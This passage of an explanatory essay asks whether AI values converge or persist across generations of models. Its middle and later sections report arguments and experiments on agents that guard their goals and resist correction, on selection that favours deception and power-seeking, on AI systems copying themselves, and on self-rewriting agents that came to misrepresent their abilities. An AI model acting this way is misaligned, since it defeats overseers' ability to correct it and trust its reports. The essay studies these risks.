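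Comparisons of models from different countries have found even closer agreement. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, turned 3,000 requests for advice posted on Reddit into multiple-choice questions. Each option expressed one of ten basic values, such as security or benevolence. The researchers counted how often five American and five Chinese models chose each value, and the profiles of every pair of models correlated at 0.99 or higher. Among 47 Americans who answered some of the same questions, correlations ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

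This contrast exaggerates the difference between models and people. Each person answered only about 107 of these questions, so if someone chose a value 10% of the time, the standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 107), or 2.9 percentage points. For a model that answered all 15,000, it is about 0.2 points. Chance therefore makes people look more different from one another than they are. Averaging thousands of answers into ten numbers can also hide disagreement on individual questions, as total scores did for the PolyPythias models. The average human profile correlated at 0.99 with the models' average, so the models may simply be choosing the advice most people would consider sensible.

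In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave two surveys of moral values to ten Chinese and ten American models. The models answered both surveys more like Americans than like Chinese people, even though the Chinese government requires models to embed socialist values. On one survey, this tendency was about a tenth weaker among the Chinese models. Asking in Chinese, or telling a model that it was Chinese, reduced the tendency only a little.

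Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, found clearer differences by asking about specific people. They had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures and then judge how favourable each description was. American models writing in English were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while Chinese models writing in Chinese were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean and Chinese leaders. This comparison combines the effects of language and country, but the researchers also found regional differences when they averaged over languages.

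These findings are compatible because each uses a different definition of the outcome. Models from both countries give similar weight to broad values such as benevolence but judge particular politicians differently. How likely bacteria were to evolve citrate use also depended on how narrowly one defined that outcome.

### Agreeing about the world

One possible explanation is the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) describes it as the claim that increasingly capable models converge on a shared statistical representation of the world, even if they differ in design, in training data or in whether they process text or images.

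A network's representation of an input is the set of internal numbers it produces for that input. One way to compare two networks is to give both the same items and find, say, each item's ten nearest neighbours in each network's representation. If four of the ten are the same, the overlap is 40%. Early results showed that more capable networks had more similar representations.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger networks can get higher similarity scores just because of their size. After they corrected for this, most of the convergence in overall structure disappeared, but the networks still matched in which items were neighbours. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction can remove the overall trend, so it remains open whether overall structure converges. *Representation Alignment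 Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence for convergence as overwhelming but says researchers disagree about what the representations converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests a more modest reading, that they may be converging on a statistical model of whatever produced their data.

Even complete agreement about the world would not settle what to want. In decision theory, the expected utility of an action is

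Σ p(outcome) × U(outcome).

The probabilities p describe the world, and the utilities U describe how much an agent wants each outcome. Suppose two systems agree that a dam has a 90% chance of powering a city and flooding a valley. If the first gives that outcome a utility of 10 and the second gives it −10, the first will favour the dam and the second will oppose it. More evidence can correct the 90% if it is wrong, but no observation of the dam can show that the utility of −10 is mistaken.

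In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues asked a single Llama model to choose as various American politicians would. Its utilities as Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with its utilities as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but at only 0.13 with its utilities as Donald Trump. The model was role-playing, but the same network, with the same knowledge, produced very different preferences.

Knowledge can still influence goals indirectly, since any capable system may learn that resources help with almost any aim. Models trained on the same text will also learn similar facts about what people value. But the charter experiments showed that a model can learn about a value without acting on it.

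### Convergence or common descent

Twenty models are not 20 independent replays of Gould's tape, because their developers use overlapping collections of web text, similar network designs and similar post-training methods, and some train on the output of other companies' models. Models that differ only in their random seed have even more in common.

Biologists face the same problem when two species share a trait, because it may have evolved twice or come from a common ancestor. They first build a family tree from other evidence, usually DNA unrelated to the trait. Then they mark which species have the trait and look for the history that requires the fewest changes. Bats and birds both have wings, but the closest living relatives of bats are wingless mammals and those of birds are crocodiles, so their wings almost certainly evolved separately.

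Details also help distinguish convergence from inheritance. A bat's wing is skin stretched between long fingers, while a bird's is feathers on an arm. Convergence tends to reproduce useful features, while inheritance also reproduces arbitrary ones. If two species have the same useless gene, broken in the same place, they very probably inherited it from a common ancestor.

By this standard, some of the similarity between models looks inherited. Jiang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when describing phone cases. The task doesn't require those words, so both models may have learned from the same advertisements, or one may have learned from text that the other wrote.

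Shared sources also reduce how much a large sample can tell us. If shared sources make the results for every pair of models correlate at ρ, then n models provide as much information about the average outcome as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, 20 models are worth about 1.9 independent models, and no number of further models would raise this above 2.

*PhyloLM* (2024) tries to draw family trees of language models. It treats prompts as genes and the ways models continue them as variants of those genes, then groups models that continue prompts similarly. It recovered the known history of five models in the Mistral family, except for the position of the root. It also placed most of the Llama, Qwen and Pythia models on separate branches by family.

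Such a tree can reveal undisclosed relationships, but it can't be used to distinguish convergence from descent without other evidence, because it is built from similarities in the models' output. GPT-3, Meta's OPT and some Falcon models appeared closer to one another than other families did, although Meta trained OPT from scratch. Similar training data could explain that. A tree built from records of each model's weights, training data and teacher models would depend less on similar output.

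### Distillation across the tree

A tree also assumes that lineages stay separate after they split. Bacteria violate this assumption by exchanging plasmids, as do AI developers through distillation, which means training one model on another's output. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes how distillation has spread from academic experiments to industry. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. In 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material for smaller Qwen models.

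Both studies that found close agreement between Chinese and American models included GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B. The Shanghai project shows that a model from a Chinese developer isn't necessarily trained separately from American ones. But the project modified its own copy of Qwen, so it doesn't show that the version in those studies had learned from OpenAI's models.

Sources disagree about how much distillation contributes even to capabilities. According to AsiaOne, a US official said Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor among several. Its effect on values could be larger or smaller. Answers to coding problems contain few opinions, but answers to requests for advice show what the teacher model recommends and refuses. A student model can learn those habits without the hidden signals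 involved in subliminal learning.

The American leaning that Haslett and colleagues found could also have explanations other than distillation. Chinese developers may train on large amounts of English web text, which could have the same effect. Chatbot output is now common on the web, so it can enter anyone's training data without deliberate copying.

### What a clean test needs

A clean test would start with several bodies of text that different teams had gathered separately, preferably in different languages and from before chatbots were common. The teams would train models on each body of text using several recipes, each with a different network design and post-training method. No model would learn from another model's output or scores. Four bodies of text, four recipes and three random seeds per combination would require 48 models. Researchers could then compare the values of pairs of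 models that shared text, a recipe, both or neither. Close agreement between pairs that shared neither would be evidence of convergence, while agreement only between pairs that shared text would point to the data as the source.

The researchers would also have to measure values in the same way for every model. They would need to ask each model the same questions in several formats, with a neutral option, and include tasks in which the model has to act on its choice. People should write the answer options, and a group of people should answer enough of the questions for a fair comparison with the models.

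Even then, every model would have learned from human writing, so the test could not show what a system without that background would value. Cost is a more immediate obstacle. Training 48 large models from scratch would be very expensive, and small models, though affordable, often have preferences too incoherent to compare.

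## Systems that shape their own successors

A clean test of convergence needs models that never learned from one another, but developers increasingly use models to build other models. In Avida and in ordinary training, an environment or a developer determines which changes persist. When a system helps choose changes to itself or its successor, its current values influence which values come next.

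A hypothetical example shows how much this can matter. Suppose one model answers a certain kind of request cautiously 60% of the time, and another does so 40% of the time. In each round of training, developers collect a model's answers, discard half of the incautious ones and train the model to reproduce the rest, which doubles the odds of a cautious answer. After four rounds, the models are cautious 96% and 91% of the time, so the gap between them has shrunk from 20 points to 5. Now suppose instead that each model filters its own answers and discards half of whichever kind it gives less often. The first model still reaches 96%, but the second falls to 4%, so the gap grows to 92 points.

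A model influences its own training data whenever it learns from its own attempts, as in reinforcement learning. This doesn't happen in ordinary pretraining, where developers choose the text in advance. An agent can also edit its own code, the program that gives a language model its instructions, tools and memory, without changing the model's weights. Finally, a model can help train the next one by writing examples, scoring answers or running experiments. Its values then reach the new model only through this work.

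AI systems already do much of this work. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's agents worked without help and completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that the agents failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). These figures measure labour, not influence over values. Fixing a bug probably has little effect on what the next model prefers, but scoring examples of good conduct could have a large effect.

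### Why an agent might protect its goals

The best-known reason to expect values to persist comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007), published in 2008, argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless something counteracts them. His *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives a ten-minute version.

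An agent with a goal chooses actions by their expected results. Changing its own software affects everything it does afterwards, so an improvement is very valuable to it, but a change to its goal is usually disastrous by the standards of its present goal. If an agent that loves books acquires the goal of burning them, it will work against what it now wants. An agent with a goal therefore has a reason to protect its utility function, which assigns a utility to each outcome.

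This argument implies both convergence and contingency. Agents with very different origins would develop the same drives, including drives to protect themselves and to acquire resources, but each would keep its own goal.

Omohundro allows three exceptions. An agent's goal might refer to its own utility function, so that changing the function achieves the goal. The function might take up so much memory that deleting unused parts is worthwhile. Or an agent might add a desire to take revenge even when this harms the agent, and show that desire to others as a deterrent. He considers the first two unlikely in practice. The third is more interesting because it means other agents can give a system a reason to change what it wants.

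Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) turned the argument into theorems in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and found that it holds only under certain conditions. In their model, each action combines something the agent does in the world with a choice of the goal or decision rule it will use next. The agent adds up the utility it expects at each step, giving later steps less weight.

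One of their examples is a chess-playing agent that finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns the maximum, 1. Suppose that the agent earns 0.5 per step while it tries to win and 0.1 once it stops trying, and that each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. Keeping the goal is then worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5. The value of changing the goal depends on how the agent evaluates the future.

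| Type of agent | Goal used to judge the future | Does it foresee acting differently? | Value of keeping the goal | Value of changing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The new one | Makes no difference | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | The present one | No | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | The present one | Yes | 5 | 1.4 |

The hedonistic agent changes its goal because it will then rate everything as perfect. The ignorant agent expects to go on playing as it does now even if its goal changes, so it is indifferent to the change and might damage itself by accident. The realistic agent foresees that if it changed its goal, it would stop trying after the first step, for a total value of 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1.4, so it keeps its goal.

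Everitt and colleagues proved that a realistic agent that starts out choosing optimally will make only harmless changes to itself. An earlier proof had shown only that an agent could leave itself unchanged and still be optimal, not that every optimal agent would act safely. The theorem doesn't rule out a chess-playing agent tampering with the chess program so that it reports false wins.

A realistic agent would also resist correction if its designers had specified its goal wrongly. If they wanted it to learn its goal gradually, it would have a reason to stop learning, and it might also stop exploring. The agent would keep whatever goal it had when it first became able to defend it, so the period just before that could matter more than anything later.

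### Goals too unstable to protect

Everitt and colleagues assume that an agent has a well-defined utility function, can modify itself in any way at any time, and knows what each modification will do. Current language models fall well short of these assumptions. Their stated preferences can change with the format of a question, and 164 examples were enough to override a model's commitment to its charter. A model also doesn't choose its own gradient steps. It can influence them through its attempts in reinforcement learning, but it could do so deliberately only if it knew how its answers affect its weights.

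The philosopher Maarten Boudry raises a more general objection in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026). He thinks arguments like Omohundro's rest on contested assumptions about how cognition and motivation are linked. For instance, a system might be very capable without caring what later versions of itself do.

Omohundro answers the problem of unstable goals by arguing that inconsistent preferences waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep driving in circles, and competitors can exploit such preferences. He expects a self-improving system to remove even weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet. Mazeika and colleagues found some support for this: larger models make fewer circular choices.

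But becoming consistent doesn't determine which goals a system ends up with. Omohundro mentions a robot that wants to play both chess and checkers and has to decide how much weight to give each. Many weightings would be consistent, and the robot could settle on any of them. If goals stabilise in this way, minor influences while they are settling could have permanent effects.

### Competition between lineages

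Agents that protect their goals perfectly can still disappear if other agents spread faster. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that such selection will shape AI systems whatever their designers intended. Natural selection needs variation, traits that persist across generations, and differences in how well variants spread. Competing companies supply all three when they adapt agents to different jobs, copy the designs that work and abandon the others.

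In a fictional scenario, Hendrycks compares an agent told never to break the law with one told not to get caught breaking it. The second has more options, so it generally does better and companies adopt more agents like it. As AI systems take over the development of new ones, he expects the original designers' intentions to "quickly become irrelevant". *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) adds that an AI can expand its influence by helping people build more intelligent successors that are harder to interpret, even if it doesn't intend to reduce human control.

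If Hendrycks is right, AI lineages that start with very different values will converge on deception, power-seeking and weak moral constraints, so designing the first systems carefully will offer little protection.

His main critics, Boudry and Friederich, accept in *The Selfish Machine* that AI systems meet the minimal conditions for natural selection. Dogs meet them too, and breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient. Blind selection, in which nobody chooses who reproduces, can be expected to produce selfishness. So far, people decide which AI systems to develop and release, which makes these systems domesticated in the biological sense. The outcome therefore depends on what the breeders want, and it isn't necessarily safe, since an army could breed for lethality.

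An AI that understood the selection criteria could hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich reply that this scenario assumes the selfishness that selection was supposed to explain. That is a good reply to Hendrycks, but it is less reassuring in general, because training could produce selfishness and selection might then fail to remove it.

Evolutionary biologists on the other side of the debate think even careful breeding can fail. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. In their later *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they argue that breeders can judge complex systems only by their behaviour and may therefore miss rare catastrophic failures. For example, a system that fails disastrously in one situation out of 100,000 has a 90% chance of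 passing 10,000 random tests. They also cite reports of AI systems copying themselves without explicit instructions, which they think could open the way to an ecosystem scenario.

AI evolution could also be much faster than biological evolution. According to a statement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, AI systems could pass on acquired traits and improve by design, without waiting for random mutations. The statement recommends keeping their reproduction under complete, centralised human control.

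Whether the starting point matters depends largely on who or what does the selecting. Lineages should converge on whatever spreads best in blind competition, and on whatever the breeders favour under human breeding. But Boudry and Friederich expect self-improving systems to direct their own evolution. In that case, the result would depend on the values those systems already had.

### A model with two states

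A simple calculation shows how long a starting value might last. Suppose that a lineage of AI systems either has some value or lacks it. In each generation, a lineage that has the value loses it with probability u, and one that lacks it gains it with probability v. If a share pₙ of lineages has the value in generation n, the next share is

pₙ₊₁ = (1 − u)pₙ + v(1 − pₙ).

This share stops changing when it equals v / (u + v). Its distance from that level is multiplied by 1 − u − v in every generation, so after n generations a fraction (1 − u − v)ⁿ of the initial distance remains. The table compares a group of lineages that all began with the value and a group that all began without it.

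| u | v | Initial difference left after 10 generations | After 100 generations | Long-run share with the value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 90% | 37% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 82% | 13% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 35% | 0.003% | 90% |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 99.8% | 98% | 50% |

In the first row, lineages never regain a lost value, so 37% of those that began with it still have it after 100 generations. In the third row, 90% of lineages end up with the value whether or not they began with it. As with genetic algorithms, the influence of the starting point can disappear in the limit without disappearing within a realistic time.

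The last row could represent agents that protect their goals. They hardly change in 100 generations, but after 10,000 only 14% of the initial difference is left. How long 10,000 generations take depends on how fast AI systems replace one another. Hendrycks thinks millions or billions of generations could pass within a human lifetime.

In the model, the outcome also depends on what developers compare a new system with. If they test every generation against a fixed standard and restore a missing value half the time (u = 0.01 and v = 0.5), 98% of lineages have the value in the long run, and the starting point has almost no influence after ten generations. If each system instead checks only that its successor shares its own values, both u and v become small, which preserves the starting values whether they are good or bad.

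This model leaves out selection, which can change a population even if no lineage changes its values. If 99% of systems start with a value that gives them 10% fewer successors per generation than the rest, their share falls to 34% after 50 generations and 0.3% after 100. Omohundro could therefore be right about individual agents while Hendrycks is right about the population.

The model also assumes that u and v are constant. In the example where AI models filtered their own answers, the direction of change depended on the current state, so the initial difference grew. Lineages in the model also have no memory, whereas Huang and colleagues found that AI models relearn a lost behaviour faster after longer initial training. Real values come in degrees and affect one another, and a change in a shared training method could alter many lineages at once.

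### Selection without strategy

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, tested selection on its own. They put 20 agents in a market where each had to solve an arithmetic problem every round. All the agents used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their written instructions. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, with instructions the model wrote by varying those of a successful agent. Agents received no feedback and didn't know the market existed, so they couldn't plan around its rules.

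Every answer, right or wrong, earned 100 units. One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer, so an agent had to be right at least 80% of the time to break even. The other charged one unit per token (a short piece of text) of output and did not penalise errors. In a neutral condition, two random agents were replaced each round by offspring of random parents. Each condition had ten runs of 25 rounds.

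| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Founding lineages left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 |

Every run with a charge for tokens ended with lower accuracy than every run with fines. In eight of the ten runs with the charge, all the final agents descended from a single founder, yet the behaviour was still repeatable. However, every founder came from a variation on the same short instruction, so the experiment provides little evidence about very different starting points. Pilgrim and colleagues could test such starting points by putting agents with cautious instructions and agents with hasty ones into the same market.

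Accuracy collapsed in the second market even though nothing there rewarded errors. Agents that wrote less also calculated less carefully, and across all agents the correlation between accuracy and output length was 0.82. Cell size in Lenski's bacteria may have increased for a similar reason. This supports Hendrycks's claim that competition can produce traits nobody chose, though the trait here was carelessness rather than selfishness.

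In the neutral condition, accuracy rose without any selection, perhaps because the model tended to add detail when it rewrote instructions. With ten runs, the increase was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. If the increase is real, the rewriting model's tendencies may be another influence on a lineage, pushing it in a particular direction, as when v is larger than u in the two-state model.

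### Agents that rewrite themselves

In the market experiment, a separate request to the model produced each new set of instructions. Other systems change their own code. Jürgen Schmidhuber described the original proposal for such a system, the Gödel machine, in 2003. It would rewrite itself only after proving that the change increased its expected utility, so it would judge every change by its present goal. Such proofs are rarely possible in practice.

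*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) replaces proof with testing. Coding agents modify their own code, and the system archives some of the resulting agents and discards the rest. Any archived agent can become the parent of a new one. Like Lenski's freezer, the archive lets the search return to an earlier branch, which should make a bad early change less harmful. But good results on coding tests don't show whether an agent has kept its values, since a value that doesn't affect the score is like a neutral trait.

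The agents also can't change how the system chooses parents or maintains the archive, which limits their influence over their own evolution. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), the newer systems Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can edit the modification procedure itself. This brings them closer to the situation in which present values help select future ones.

The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two other successors. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search with a measure based on clades, each consisting of an agent and all its descendants. This resembles potentiation, since an agent with an ordinary score may have excellent descendants. Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while it works on a software problem.

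Self-improvement can also produce changes that nobody asked for. Pilgrim and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Ying and colleagues in which agents bid for contracts, reflected on the results and rewrote their own instructions. The agents began to misrepresent their abilities, which won them more contracts. In another 2026 experiment, by Tian, a language model wrote strategic advice for two competing sellers, and the sellers used it to coordinate their prices. In 2025, El and Zou found that training models to win an audience's approval also made them behave more harmfully.

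All three experiments rewarded the bad behaviour, so they are better evidence that incentives can change values than that self-modification makes values drift. To measure the effect of the starting point, experimenters would have to give some agents a strong initial commitment to honesty and see whether it slowed or prevented the change.

### Chains and generations of language models

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) summarises experiments by Perez and colleagues in which language models received a story, rewrote it and passed it on, with no selection. The stories tended to change in bursts separated by stable periods. Models that exchanged stories with more partners produced more uniform ones, and the results depended on the rewriting instruction.

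In a similar experiment, Acerbi and Stubbersfield found that models, like people, were more likely to retain social and negative information than other kinds. In a long enough chain, these biases could replace much of the original story. Chains that began with different stories would then become more alike, but they would still reflect the model's training.

Vallinder and Hughes added selection in a game about generosity. Twelve agents began with 10 units each and met in random pairs. One agent in each pair could give some of its units to the other, who received twice the amount given. Donors could see how generous the recipient had been in the previous round, and could follow a chain of earlier donations up to three rounds back. After 12 rounds, the richer half survived. Six new agents then read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own. They did five runs with each of three models,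 and each run lasted ten generations.

Cooperation increased on average among agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but not reliably among those based on Gemini 1.5 Flash. It declined slightly in all five runs with GPT-4o. In sample strategies, the opening donation rose from 40% to 62% between the first and last generations for Claude, and fell from 20% to 6% for GPT-4o. Changing the multiplier from 2 to 1.5 or 3 did not change the overall pattern.

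The five Claude runs also differed from one another. The average first-generation donation was 44% and 47% in the two runs that failed to develop cooperation, and 50%, 53% and 54% in the three that succeeded. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a population that starts below some threshold of generosity is bound to end in mutual selfishness. If so, small initial differences would grow, unlike in the two-state model.

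Five runs are weak evidence for a threshold. If initial generosity made no difference and two runs failed at random, there would be a one in ten chance that they were the two that started out least generous. Vallinder and Hughes did not control how generous the first generation's strategies were. Assigning opening donations of, say, 40%, 45%, 50% and 55% to many populations would be a much better test.

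It is also unclear how much of the difference between models came from selection. In the best Claude run, new agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while in the best GPT-4o run they were often less generous. If each model tended to shift the advice in one direction when rewriting it, this pattern could appear even if survival were random. Vallinder and Hughes propose testing for such a tendency by comparing new agents' strategies against a fixed background population. It would help explain why Claude and GPT-4o moved in opposite directions, but not why two of the five Claude runs failed.
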